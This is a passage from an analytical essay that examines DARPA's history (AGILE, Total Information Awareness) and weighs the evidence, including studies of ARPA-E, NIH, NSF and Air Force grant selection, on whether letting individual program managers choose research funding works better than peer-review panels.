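AGILE also had victims. In 1961 a test centre that ARPA had set up in Saigon began trials of chemicals that strip the leaves from trees. Between 1962 and 1971 the US military sprayed roughly 20 million gallons of herbicide over Vietnam to expose enemy fighters and destroy crops. Much of it was Agent Orange, which contained a highly toxic dioxin, and many Vietnamese people and American veterans later suffered illnesses linked to it. President Kennedy approved the campaign and the armed forces carried it out, but ARPA's tests helped make it possible. Sharon Weinberger gives AGILE a central place in *The Imagineers of War* (2017), her history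 of DARPA.

Comparing AGILE with IPTO is more useful than comparing either with a modern agency, because both worked under the loose controls of the 1960s. IPTO's leaders knew their field thoroughly, funded strong laboratories and could wait years for results. AGILE's staff worked on a war already under way and on social and political problems the agency knew little about. If freedom from panels had been enough to produce good research, AGILE should have done much better. Premise 2 therefore has to be narrowed to say that discretion helps when the person who has it is an expert and has time.

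AGILE also makes success harder to define. DARPA often judges a program by its transition to users, and the defoliants were very successful by that standard.

### Total Information Awareness

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, DARPA set up the Information Awareness Office under John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan. Its main program, Total Information Awareness, aimed to find terrorist plots by searching for patterns in large collections of records, possibly including records of people's travel, purchases and medical treatment. Poindexter had promoted the idea himself, so the vision again came from an office head.

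When newspapers reported on the program in late 2002, many people feared that the government might search the records of people it did not suspect of anything. Poindexter's past added to the alarm, because a jury had convicted him of misleading Congress about secret arms sales to Iran, although an appeals court overturned the verdict. DARPA changed the program's name to Terrorism Information Awareness, but the objections continued. Poindexter resigned in August 2003, after a separate outcry over a planned market in which traders could have bet on political events in the Middle East. Congress closed the office soon afterwards, but let some of its tools continue in classified intelligence work.

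The program's leaders misjudged what the public would accept. Nobody learned whether the technology would have worked, so the program should not be counted as a technical failure. A conventional panel of computer scientists might well have missed the problem too, since it would have been asking about algorithms. But DARPA's checks, mostly technical questions from a director, offered no better protection. Windham says that DARPA's successes and lack of scandals help persuade Congress to leave it alone, and Congress did intervene after this scandal.

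### How often programs succeed

Four cases are too few to show how DARPA's programs usually turn out. Benjamin Reinhardt, who studies and runs research organisations, writes in an essay on the agency excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why and how does DARPA work?* (2020) that only 5 to 10 of every 100 programs produce transformative research. DARPA's admirers often repeat this figure. Reinhardt adds that the agency ends only 10 percent of projects early.

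The first figure probably comes from Ranka, whose estimate has the same numbers and appeared a year earlier. If so, its meaning changed, because Ranka meant programs that meet their goals and reach users. A program can do both without transforming anything, and one that misses its goals can still lead to something important. Ranka's estimate was also a former manager's impression, not a count, so it can't support a precise claim about how often DARPA programs succeed.

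One study, *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson 2001), did count outcomes. A research team at the Potomac Institute, a think tank near Washington, used budget records, directors' statements and calls for proposals to identify the programs that DARPA had started in fiscal year 1991. The team found 18, leaving out one on illegal drugs as untypical, then interviewed PMs and others to learn what had become of the programs. Choosing a single year in advance was a sensible way to avoid picking only successes.

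Twelve of the 18 programs, or 67 percent, had passed a product to the armed forces or to a major weapons program within about ten years. The researchers had expected about 25 percent, and data on commercial product development suggested a similar figure. They offered some reasons for the higher rate, including that nine of the programs either aimed specifically to get technology into use or shared costs with groups of companies. Seven of those nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine, or 56 percent.

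The team also graded each product's impact as significant, very significant or disruptive. None of the twelve was rated disruptive, but the sample is too small to show that DARPA had stopped producing breakthroughs. Even if one program in twenty led to something disruptive, a group of 18 programs would produce nothing disruptive about 40 percent of the time.

DARPA paid for Richardson's study, and a DARPA program manager contributed information and ideas. But bias may explain little of the large gap between Richardson's 67 percent success rate and Ranka's 5 to 10 percent, because Richardson counted programs as successes if they passed on a useful product, even if they had not met their original goals. Anyone citing either figure needs to say how success was defined.

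The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to answer the same question in 2015. It reviewed 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between 2010 and 2014, but could not give a reliable transition rate because DARPA defined and recorded transitions inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have shown little about failures, because the review excluded programs that DARPA had abandoned.

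The auditors then examined a randomly chosen ten of the programs to see what had helped. The most important factors were military or commercial demand and a connection to a subject in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were usually visible at the start. This could mean that PMs who choose their problems well get better results, or equally that programs with a waiting customer are easier, whoever runs them.

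GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it to PMs, who had little training for it. GAO recommended more training, regular reviews of transition plans and wider release of technical data. The Department of Defense disagreed, and by June 2018 GAO had closed all three recommendations as not implemented. The department's position is understandable, since DARPA sees its job as showing what is possible rather than delivering finished equipment, according to Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015).

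A high transition rate may even be a bad sign. In an earlier GAO review, defense programs that help move fairly mature technology into use reported an average transition rate of more than 70 percent. DARPA could probably raise its rate by choosing safer work. Elliott, the PM who ran AI programs, told Statecraft that if none of DARPA's programs failed, the agency would not be taking enough risk. He also said that very few fail completely, because most programs that miss their goals still advance their fields. Both remarks are reasonable, but together they make it hard to imagine results that would count against the agency.

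### What the histories leave out

The poor records affect everything people infer from DARPA's past. Richardson found at least 124 unclassified products that the agency had passed to the armed forces in forty years, or about three a year. By definition, that list includes only successes. The researchers did not try to document all the failures and acknowledged that they therefore could not explain why transitions fail.

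Some failures become famous, usually because they are funny. The Congressional Research Service mentions research in the 1970s on spying by telepathy, and a "mechanical elephant" for carrying loads through the jungles of Vietnam. A program that spent four years on a material, did not improve it enough and closed quietly is much less likely to appear in a history. But an outsider would need to know about such programs to judge a typical PM's decisions.

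Modest successes also go unrecorded. When Richardson's team studied the 1991 programs in detail, it found that its earlier list for the 1990s had missed half of the products that came from them. This happens partly because PMs leave, and partly because companies sell the results to the armed forces without mentioning who paid for the early work. The gaps in the record therefore don't always make DARPA look better, and nobody knows whether they do so overall. A footnote in the study suggests that the agency may have had a reason for counting so badly, because Congress had misread such numbers in the past and often expected more than was realistic.

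Dividing the credit is just as difficult. Richardson's team required only that DARPA had played a substantial part, and did not try to work out each contributor's share. In one of its cases, a group of companies that DARPA supported developed a new kind of laser for sending data. The market for these lasers had reached $10 billion a year by 2001. The PM told the researchers that the technology had been on the verge of a breakthrough and that DARPA's money pushed it through. If that is right, DARPA deserves credit for the time it saved, perhaps a few years of benefit, rather than for the whole market.

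Enthusiasts tend to be less careful about credit. Elliott told Statecraft that in many ways DARPA "literally invented the modern world." His best example is Douglas Engelbart, who in 1968 gave a public demonstration of the mouse, on-screen editing and a video call. ARPA supported Engelbart when many of his colleagues thought him a crank, and Licklider deserves praise for that. But Elliott also credits Engelbart with inventing the keyboard, which typists had used since the nineteenth century. He also leaves out NASA and the Air Force, which had funded Engelbart's laboratory too.

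These problems weaken premise 2 even more than premise 1. A historian can at least show that DARPA paid for something valuable. Showing that the PM's discretion made the difference would require cases in which PMs had less discretion and their programs went worse because of it. Richardson's study has a little evidence of this kind. Each of the four successful programs that aimed to get technology into use had a determined champion, either the PM or a contractor, while two of the unsuccessful programs lacked one over the long term. But people find it easier to stay enthusiastic about work that is going well, and promoting a finished product is a different task from choosing which research to fund.

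Adam Russell, another former program manager, calls the many explanations of why DARPA works "predictions" in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Intelligible Failure*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The same successes can support rival explanations, because DARPA had all the proposed features at the same time.

### The reply from skewed returns

Defenders of DARPA can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a few great successes make the agency an excellent investment. If a hundred programs cost $50 million each, one result worth $10 billion would cover the $5 billion total twice, even if the other 99 programs produced nothing. The internet has been worth far more than that, so DARPA might have repaid its budget many times over even if it deserves only a small share of the credit.

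Fuchs (2019), who co-wrote a description of the ARPA model with Azoulay, argues that ordinary measures of innovation suit these agencies poorly, because politicians must decide whether to renew a program before an idea with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success can be shown to work. She also calls large-scale causal evaluation of such agencies "elusive".

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks a high failure rate discredits DARPA, but it does much less to show that DARPA chose better than another funder would have, because very rare successes depend heavily on luck. Suppose an agency starts 18 programs a year, as DARPA apparently did in 1991, for 60 years, or 1,080 programs in total. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to something on the scale of the internet, the agency should expect about one such success, but it has about a 34 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,080)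 of getting none. An agency whose staff were twice as good at choosing would still have about a 12 percent chance of getting none, so someone comparing the two agencies after 60 years could easily prefer the worse one.

DARPA has had several great successes, which makes luck a less convincing explanation for its whole record. But the comparison in premise 1 requires a similar tally for other funders, with the same rules for sharing credit and the same effort to find failures. Existing histories of DARPA don't provide this. They make it very plausible that the agency's research has been worth its cost, but they don't show whether the same money would have achieved as much elsewhere.

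The argument from skewed returns also applies to harm. If one program in a thousand can justify all the others, one bad enough program can cancel the gains of many good ones. A defender who gives ARPA some credit for the internet, which thousands of other people built, should also give it some blame for the spraying in Vietnam, where its part was also early and partial. Judging a funder's discretion only by its best results is therefore risky, particularly in a field where a grant could do damage as well as fail.

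## Evidence on letting one person choose what to fund

Histories of DARPA seldom record which proposals a program manager turned down, let alone what a review panel would have funded instead. At ARPA-E, the energy agency modelled on DARPA, by contrast, outside experts score every full proposal, but program directors do not have to follow the scores. Researchers with access to the agency's files can therefore compare the directors' choices with those the scores alone would have produced.

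A funder can give one person discretion over the agenda (the problems to work on), the projects (the proposals to support) and the people (the researchers to back). A DARPA PM has some discretion over all three. Someone may be good at spotting a promising problem and poor at judging who will solve it, so evidence about one kind of decision is weak evidence about the others.

### How ARPA-E's program directors used their freedom

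*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines how ARPA-E chose projects, using the agency's internal records of proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. It excludes the agency's open calls, which cover every kind of energy technology, because several program directors decided on those together. The remaining 1,216 proposals were submitted to 33 programs, each with a goal that a program director had already set. The goal of one program, BEEST, was to develop batteries for electric cars at about $250 per kilowatt-hour, when the usual cost was $800 to $1,200. Nine of its 74 full proposals were selected.

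Most proposals had two to four reviewers. Each reviewer gave marks from 1 to 5 for likely impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan, and Goldstein and Kearney combined these marks into an overall score. Applicants could reply to the reviewers' comments. The program director then recommended which proposals to fund. ARPA-E's director made the formal selection, but staff said in interviews that the vast majority of selections followed the recommendation, so in practice one person usually decided. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of the proposals.

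To see how far these decisions departed from the reviews, Goldstein and Kearney compared the proposals each program selected with the same number of top-scoring ones. If a program had selected nine proposals, they compared those with the nine that had the highest average scores. A *promoted project* is one that ARPA-E funded even though its average score was too low to put it in the top-scoring group. By the end of 2015, ARPA-E had completed 165 of the projects, worth $393 million in total, and 55 percent of them were promoted.

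That share is high. If the directors had picked proposals at random, about 69 percent of their choices would have been promoted, so they agreed with the reviewers only somewhat more often than they would have by chance. An extra point on a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with the 47 it would have added under a strict ranking by average score.

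### Three ways to rank the same proposals

Which proposals should win depends on how reviewers' scores are combined. Goldstein and Kearney considered ranking proposals by their mean, lowest or highest score. Suppose, for example, that a program can fund two of four proposals, each with three reviews.

| Proposal | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5, 4, 4 | 4.17 | 4 | 4.5 |
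| B | 5, 4, 1 | 3.33 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3, 3, 2 | 2.67 | 2 | 3 |

A panel that ranks proposals by mean score funds A and C. So does a panel that ranks by lowest score, which favours proposals that nobody dislikes. A panel that ranks by highest score funds A and B, because it counts B's one enthusiastic reviewer and ignores the reviewer who gave it a 1. A director who funds A and B has therefore promoted B relative to a panel using mean or lowest scores, but has made the same choice as a panel using highest scores. D loses under all three rules, and a director who funds it disagrees with all three reviewers.

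ARPA-E's directors often funded projects that a panel would have turned down under any of the three scoring rules. This was true of 28 percent of the completed projects, while 27 percent would have won under all three rules. A panel that went by the lowest score would have turned down 52 percent of the completed projects, and one that went by the highest score, the most adventurous rule, would still have turned down 47 percent.

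Among proposals with the same average score, the directors tended to prefer those on which the reviewers disagreed. In the example, Goldstein and Kearney's estimates imply that C's higher average raises its chance of winning by about 8 percentage points relative to B, but the wider spread of B's scores raises B's chance by about 21 points relative to C. B would therefore be about 12 points more likely to win.

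Two reviewers are too few to measure disagreement well, and when Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the preference for disagreement was no longer statistically significant. Among proposals with the same median and lowest scores, however, those with a higher top score were more likely to win, and this estimate became larger and more precise after the same exclusion. The lowest score made little difference. The directors seem to have wanted proposals with at least one strong supporter, whether or not anyone else objected. They may not have been following that supporter, though, since a director who formed an independent opinion of B might have agreed with the reviewer who loved it.

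Reviewers' scores for technical merit and impact predicted the program directors' choices, while scores for qualifications and management had little or no connection with them. So this is evidence about choosing projects, with almost no bearing on whether program directors are good at picking people. The directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", even when the average score was the same. If one reviewer in three used the word, a proposal's chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. But Goldstein and Kearney tested fifteen words, and this one appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, so the result could easily be due to chance.

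Directors may have promoted some proposals without disagreeing with reviewers about their quality. They told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted a mixture of technical approaches, so that at least one might reach the program's goal. BEEST, for instance, paid for new electrode materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that used no lithium. The director read every proposal and could see which ones duplicated something better, while a typical reviewer read only six. A panel that read every proposal would have the same advantage.

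### Whether the promoted projects did as well

Premise 2 of the argument from precedent requires directors to choose differently from panels and at least as well. Of the 165 completed projects, 45 percent had produced a publication and 42 percent a patent application. Thirty-two percent had some of what Goldstein and Kearney call market engagement, meaning signs of commercial progress such as private investment, a new company or a product on sale. Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with others in the same program, allowing for the size of the initial award and the type of organisation doing the work. When they defined promotion by the mean score, they found no significant difference on any measure.

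Goldstein and Kearney write that promoted projects "perform equally well on average", but their estimates are too imprecise to support that claim. They estimate that promoted projects were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, with a standard error of 7.6 points. The standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance if someone could repeat the study many times. By the usual convention, the data are compatible with any true difference within about two standard errors of the estimate, which here means anything from about 20 points worse to 9 points better. The difference is not significant because that range includes zero, but the range also includes a fall of 20 points, which would be very large when only 45 percent of projects published anything. The range for patent applications is wider, from about 20 points worse to 25 points better.

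Harsh reviewers may have spotted real problems. Projects promoted by the lowest score, like B in the example, were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application. They were also about 11 points less likely to produce any output, although the evidence for that is weaker. These were the two differences that stood out among fifteen comparisons, and both favoured the projects reviewers liked. But one or two would probably look this striking by chance, so they don't establish that a single terrible review predicts failure.

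The main problem is that nobody knows how the rejected proposals would have done, and a larger study of the same kind would make the estimates more precise without fixing this. A director who funds A and B instead of A and C has made a good decision if B does better than C would have. Goldstein and Kearney could observe B but not C, so they had to compare B with A, which the director also chose. If B does as well as A, perhaps the director saw merit that the reviewers had missed. Or perhaps the scores were nearly worthless, and choosing low-scoring proposals at random would have worked just as well.

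Research on peer review has the same difficulty. Goldstein and Kearney describe a dispute about grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. Li and Agha (2015) found that projects with better review scores went on to produce more publications and citations, but Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the data and found that scores were informative only for the very best proposals. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, an analysis of 39,337 NIH applications of which 17.4 percent won funding, suggests that such studies may underestimate how well scores predict results because they look only at funded projects. These have a narrow range of scores, which makes any relationship between scores and results harder to detect. ARPA-E's funded projects have a much wider range of scores, but those with low scores were funded only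 because a program director liked them.

Two other features of ARPA-E make the results hard to interpret. Its program directors manage the projects they choose and may have worked harder to rescue their controversial picks, so a good result could reflect good management of a doubtful choice. The agency also aims to transform the energy system, which takes decades, but the oldest projects had started only six years before the study ended. Average output may be the wrong measure if a few enormous successes matter most, but 165 young projects are far too few to show whether the directors found any such successes.

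### Staff discretion over people

The best-known evidence against discretion is *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* (Ginther and Heggeness, 2020), which studied NIH fellowships worth around $60,000 each for scientists who had recently finished their doctorates. Outside reviewers score the applications, and staff at one of NIH's institutes then decide which to fund. Only about one applicant in ten was in a funding round in which staff strictly followed the scores.

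Ginther and Heggeness followed 14,276 people who applied for a fellowship between 1996 and 2008 to see who had won an NIH grant to lead their own research by 2015. Staff had "reached" for some applicants whose scores were too poor to win a fellowship on the ranking alone, and had "skipped" others with better scores to pay for them. The study focused on these two groups. Judging by the sizes of the groups it compared, staff reached for about 1,270 people, or roughly one fellow in seven. ARPA-E's directors departed from the scores far more often.

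The applicants whom staff reached for were 5.1 percentage points less likely to win a research grant later than the applicants staff skipped, even though only the first group received the fellowship. For comparison, about 27 percent of all fellows eventually won a research grant. The fellowship seems to have been an advantage, since those whom staff reached for did better than applicants with poor scores who received nothing. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer review predicts scientific success better than staff discretion does.

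This is a more direct test than the one at ARPA-E, because Ginther and Heggeness could follow the people staff rejected. But the result is less secure than their conclusion suggests. They had to match applicants on characteristics such as age, field and degree, and staff may have known things about the candidates that were not in the data. When they tried a second method of matching, the gap shrank from 5.1 points to 3.5, with a standard error of 2.5, too uncertain to distinguish from no gap. They describe the results of the two methods as similar, which is fair for most of their comparisons but not for this one.

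The measure of success also favours the reviewers. NIH uses peer review to award research grants, so a scientist who impresses one set of reviewers at 30 may impress another at 40 without being any better at science. The staff may also have had other aims. An institute that wants more people in a neglected specialty could sensibly choose a slightly weaker candidate who works in it, but Ginther and Heggeness would count that choice as a mistake.

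The study also doesn't test one person's judgment. NIH program officers argue for their preferred candidates at a team meeting, the team makes a joint recommendation, and the institute's director or a delegate signs it. A program officer there can't fund a proposal on personal conviction alone, as an ARPA-E program director does. Ginther and Heggeness tested an institution's discretion over which people to fund. They give a reason to doubt that staff can identify promising young scientists better than reviewers can, but that is a different skill from choosing among battery proposals.

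A newer study shows that this kind of discretion can go badly. *Negotiating science funding* (Medeuov, Rodionova et al., 2025) analysed 4,488 applications to a 2017 grant competition in Kazakhstan. Anonymous experts scored the applications, and then panels of local science managers made the final decisions. The scores explained little about who won. The most important factor was how close an applicant's organisation was to the people deciding.

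At ARPA-E too, reviewers' average scores explained at most 13 percent of the variation in who won funding. The two cases probably have very different causes, since ARPA-E's directors were temporary technical experts with a defined goal. But knowing only that both funders gave little weight to reviewers' scores, we couldn't tell which was using expert judgment and which was rewarding its neighbours. A high rate of promoting lower-scored proposals is therefore not evidence of good judgment.

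### Permission that staff do not use

ARPA-E hired people who wanted to make their own choices and told them to take risks. Giving the same authority to staff at an ordinary agency may change very little. From 1990 to 2006, the National Science Foundation (NSF) let its program staff award small, short-term grants for exploratory research without outside review. Staff could spend up to 5 percent of the agency's budget this way but spent only about 0.6 percent, according to the newsletter of the Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes in how governments fund research.

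NSF replaced these grants in 2009 with two new kinds, one for urgent work and one, called EAGER, for untested ideas that might prove transformative. The reluctance continued. In 2014 the journal Science reported that NSF was spending only a fifth of what some senior officials thought it should on EAGER, and that many program officers seemed uncomfortable choosing projects without outside reviewers. The number of urgent grants jumped in 2020 as NSF responded to Covid, but fell back the next year. In 2021 NSF made fewer EAGER awards than in any previous year of the scheme's full operation.

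The Good Science Project thinks staff were afraid of looking bad. An officer who skips peer review has to take the blame if the grant fails, but nobody gets into trouble for insisting on it. The article recommends that leaders tell staff they are *expected* to use their authority, and praise them for doing so. This explanation fits what DARPA's own managers say about the value of short terms, because an NSF officer who hopes to stay for twenty years has more to lose from an embarrassing grant. But staff could have had other reasons, such as a shortage of good exploratory ideas, and the article gives no way to tell which explanation is right.

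The exploratory grants that NSF staff did make seem to have turned out well. The Good Science Project quotes an evaluation that found them "highly successful" at producing transformative results, based on citations, interviews and a survey. This is encouraging for discretion over projects, but staff made so few of these grants that they presumably saved them for the proposals they felt surest about. If they had made eight times as many, the extra ones would probably have been worse.

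For premise 3, that discretion works outside DARPA, how little NSF staff used theirs matters more than the evaluation. NSF gave its staff one element of the ARPA model, the freedom to choose projects, but left their ordinary careers and culture in place, and the staff didn't use most of that freedom.

### Whether reviewers are too cautious

People who favour individual judgment often argue that panels avoid risk. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether this comes from the reviewers themselves or from how funders combine their scores. They ran experiments with 563 biomedical scientists who had won NIH grants. In the main experiment, 313 of them ranked sets of four projects by funding priority. The titles and summaries came from real grants, but the researchers invented the review scores and assigned them at random to see how the scores affected the rankings.

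The scientists cared most about the average score. A rise of one standard deviation in the average (a typical difference between projects) made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose a project. They also slightly preferred projects that divided reviewers. When the average was the same, an equivalent rise in the spread of the scores made them 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose a project. This preference was stronger among scientists who worked close to a project's subject and almost absent among those who worked far from it.

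Experts are not always more cautious than the agencies they advise. NIH ranks proposals mainly by average score, so a project that every reviewer finds fairly good can rank the same as one that half of them love and half dislike. Some of the timidity people attribute to peer review may come from this averaging. A funder could correct for it by giving extra credit for disagreement, or by using disagreement to break ties, without letting any individual overrule a panel. Some foundations have tried a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer guarantee funding for a proposal whatever the others think. This gives one person discretion over an occasional project, and the panel decides the rest.

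The scientists' taste for risk was too weak to explain the choices ARPA-E's directors made. Carson and colleagues calculated that adopting it would change around 5 percent of funding decisions, or 10 percent if a funder used the preferences of the scientists closest to each subject, whereas more than half of ARPA-E's projects were promoted. The scientists also gave about as much weight to a very bad score as to a very good one, while ARPA-E's directors paid attention to the best score and mostly disregarded the worst. The directors must therefore have been doing more than correcting for the disagreement that average scores hide.

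In an experiment on budgets, the other 250 scientists each chose four projects out of ten and then learned that there was money for only three. They tended to drop a project that had divided its reviewers. When Carson and colleagues instead offered money for a fifth project, the scientists were not especially likely to add a controversial one. Similarly, NIH staff who chose fellows became less likely to pick applicants with poor scores after NIH's budget stopped growing quickly. Discretion may thus lead to adventurous choices mainly when a funder has plenty of money.

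All of these choices were hypothetical, and only 9 percent of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted completed the experiments. People who back a controversial project in a survey may be more careful when they are accountable for the decision. The experiments also measured only what experts say they want from a portfolio, so they cannot show whether projects that divide reviewers produce better science.

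### Who should set the agenda

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence about setting the agenda. It compares two kinds of competition that the US Air Force ran side by side to give research awards to small companies. In conventional competitions, officials specified what they wanted, sometimes in great detail. For example, they requested a coating to replace silver paint on advanced aircraft. In open competitions, introduced in 2018, companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need.

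Officials judged proposals the same way in both. Evaluators scored each one independently, and the proposals with the highest totals won, down to a cutoff that depended on the budget. Howell and colleagues could therefore compare companies just above the cutoff with companies just below it. These companies should be much alike except that some received an award, so later differences between them probably result from winning. This makes the study much better at identifying cause and effect than the ARPA-E or NIH study.

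The main sample had 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the program. Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of getting a later military contract outside the program by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Winning a conventional competition had no positive effect on any of these, although conventional awards were about $150,000 each and open ones only $50,000. It also made companies more likely to win further awards from the same program. The Air Force regarded this as a problem because some firms were living off the awards without ever selling the Air Force a useful product.

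Open competitions attracted younger companies, many from places like Silicon Valley, which might explain the competitions' success. But Howell and colleagues also found benefits among companies that had previously applied to conventional competitions. And when a conventional topic was less specific than usual, winning did lead to more patenting. The researchers think the open competitions worked because companies could offer technologies that the military did not know existed.

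The study can't show whether an expert PM sets a better agenda than the applicants would, because nobody in it had a job like a DARPA PM's. Its result seems to count against DARPA because a PM there decides what problem everyone should work on, but a good DARPA program is much less specific than the silver paint topic. In HACMS, the program on hacking-proof vehicles, the teams were given a goal and worked out for themselves how to reach it. PMs also consult researchers before writing a call for proposals, which should make them less likely to overlook a new technology.

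The Air Force's success does show that a funder can get good results by giving up control of the agenda while keeping ordinary scoring. In both kinds of competition, the evaluators' total scores decided who won, and no official could fund a favourite that scored below the cutoff. The gain came from giving companies more freedom, so it doesn't support trusting program managers.

### A test that nobody has run

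None of these studies compares one expert's choices with a panel's choices for the same money and measures what both sets of projects achieve. In a simple test, a program director and a panel could each choose from the same proposals. The funder could support every proposal they both chose and, where they disagreed, toss a coin between the director's choice and the panel's. In the earlier example, A would be funded, and a coin toss would decide between B and C. After enough coin tosses, any consistent difference in results between the two groups of projects would have to come from the way they were chosen.

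Several people have called for funders to test different ways of choosing grants. In *Advice for New Scientific Funders*, Buck (2022) urges new agencies to vary their methods deliberately, with random assignment where possible, because a funder that uses only one method can't learn whether another would be better. Ginther and Heggeness suggest randomly dividing review groups into three sets. Staff would have complete discretion in the first and would have to document every departure from the scores in the second, while in the third a lottery would choose among the proposals that reviewers rated highly. New Zealand's Health Research Council already awards some small grants by lottery, but the research Ginther and Heggeness mention on that scheme covers what applicants think of it, not what the grants produced. Carson and colleagues doubt that a large experiment on how to combine review scores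 would be politically possible at NIH.

A small funder with more freedom would also struggle to fund enough projects to compare a director's choices with a panel's. If 45 percent of the panel's projects led to a publication, as at ARPA-E, the funder would need nearly 400 disputed projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in either direction. Goldstein and Kearney's sample included 165 completed projects, promoted or not.

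## Personal networks, favouritism and accountability

DARPA's PMs spend months talking to researchers before there are any proposals to read, whereas the studies of grant selection treat a PM as someone who chooses from finished proposals. PMs also sometimes fund people they already know. Their contacts may give them better judgment than a panel would have, but may also lead to favouritism, and few PMs stay long enough for anyone to tell from their results which has happened.

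### The PM as a connector

In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs followed four semiconductor technologies that DARPA's Microsystems Technology Office supported between 1992 and 2008. Her main evidence is fifty interviews with office directors, program managers, professors and people in industry. She found many interviewees through names mentioned in early interviews, then checked her list against DARPA's archives. She also went to industry conferences and used the researchers' publications and patents to see who had worked with whom.

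One of the four technologies was silicon-germanium, a material that can make faster chips than silicon alone. A PM from the 1990s told Fuchs that his interest in it began when Eugene Fitzgerald, the founder of AmberWave, showed him that the idea was possible. Then Jason Woo of the University of California, Los Angeles brought him a graph of how the material's electrical properties changed with the amount of germanium. The graph had two points, and the PM replied that "two dots don't make a program" and asked for a third, which Woo faxed the next day. The PM sent Woo a small sum. He also phoned Bernard Meyerson at IBM, who turned out to be looking at the same effect, and gave IBM roughly $2 million.

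Fitzgerald and Meyerson had never published or patented anything together. Leading scientists often guard their early results, and Fuchs suggests the PM may have been the only person who knew what all three were doing. DARPA then made the researchers it funded present their work to each other at workshops. Chip manufacturers later adopted silicon-germanium.

A panel can only compare the proposals it receives, so it could not have made that telephone call. This is a better argument for a PM's discretion than the claim that PMs think of everything themselves. Researchers told Fuchs that the ideas were theirs, and one professor described a PM asking people he knew well to "give me the ideas". The PMs mostly agreed, saying that they needed a vision of where a technology might go but got many of the ideas by asking around. They then looked for common themes, matched them to military needs and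 funded several groups, sometimes as rivals. DARPA therefore overstates how much PMs invent when it says that every success starts with a PM's idea, and it may undervalue their work in spotting other people's inventions.

PMs kept working this way after Tether took over in 2001, but big companies now usually led the teams, with universities and start-ups as junior partners, and the workshops brought competitors together. Some people in industry valued the chance to agree on a direction, because no company could change the technology alone. But a PM who is good at steering a field can push too much of it in the same direction, and a professor who had attended one workshop complained that the companies were "all doing the same thing".

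Fuchs's choice of cases limits what she can show about results. Two of her technologies were already in mainstream production, and the other two were on lists of technologies that the industry might need. She explains convincingly how PMs help a promising technology advance, but she had no comparable set of cases in which a PM made the same decisions and the technology failed.

Colatat (2015), in *An organizational perspective to funding science*, combined 39 interviews with records of the inventions that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had reported. According to Azoulay and colleagues, he found that researchers with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those with money from other agencies. This fits Fuchs's account, although DARPA may also pick people who are more willing to work with new people. New collaborations are useful only if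 they lead to better research, which is harder to measure.

### Three reasons to fund a former employer

A PM's network usually starts with the places where the PM has worked or studied. Suppose a PM who spent ten years at a small robotics company gives that company a contract. In *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) consider three explanations for such a contract, adapted from research on bank lending, where loan officers may also know the borrowers.

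| Explanation | Why the PM funds the company | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | The PM knows things about the team that outsiders can't see. | The company does better than others with equally good public records, especially on this PM's program. |
| Selection on past record | The company has visibly done well before. | It does well, but no better than others with equally good records. |
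| Cronyism | The PM wants to help old colleagues. | It does no better than others with equally good records, and probably worse. |

Private information would be an advantage of discretion over panels, because a panel of strangers doesn't have it. Selecting on past record would not be, since anyone can count a company's patents. The explanations can also be true together, since a PM may both know that a former colleague is excellent and want to do them a favour.

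### What the funding records show

Ebrahimi and colleagues' paper is a preliminary draft dated September 2025, so the results may change, and they asked readers not to circulate it. They used freedom of information requests to obtain records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019. Each of the 8,139 observations shows what one organisation received for one project under one program manager in one year. They then collected the program managers' biographies and looked for organisations where a manager had worked or studied.

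Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate their method with Kitware, a software company. Matt Turek worked there from 2007 to 2017 and then managed a DARPA project that funded it in 2018. They count Kitware as linked on that project and on any project that starts later, even under a PM with no connection to the company. Some of their "linked" grants therefore involve no personal tie to the PM.

About 37 percent of the observations were linked. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that linked organisations received 28 percent more money per project each year, after allowing for differences between PMs, years and types of program. The difference was almost as large after they also allowed for earlier patents and earlier DARPA funding.

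Linked organisations also applied for roughly 2.7 times as many patents as the others over the next three years. But this advantage fell to between 9 and 17 percent when Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed for the patents an organisation already had. The advantage in citations from later patents fell from about 3.3 times as many to between 17 and 27 percent more. Ebrahimi and colleagues write that their estimates stay about the same size after such adjustments, which is true of the money but not of these results. The ratio held up better when they counted all later patents in the project's own industry, falling only from about 2.2 to 1.9.

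So past record explains much of the difference on some measures. Private information could explain the rest, though the size of the organisation could explain some of it too. A university or defense company with tens of thousands of former students and employees is more likely to have one of them working at DARPA, and it also files more patents.

The best evidence for private information comes from private (unlisted) companies, which are often small and which outsiders know less about. Linked private companies received more money and applied for over a third more patents relevant to their projects, even allowing for past record. Linked universities showed no significant gain in either. This is roughly what one would expect if a former employee's knowledge matters most where public information is scarce.

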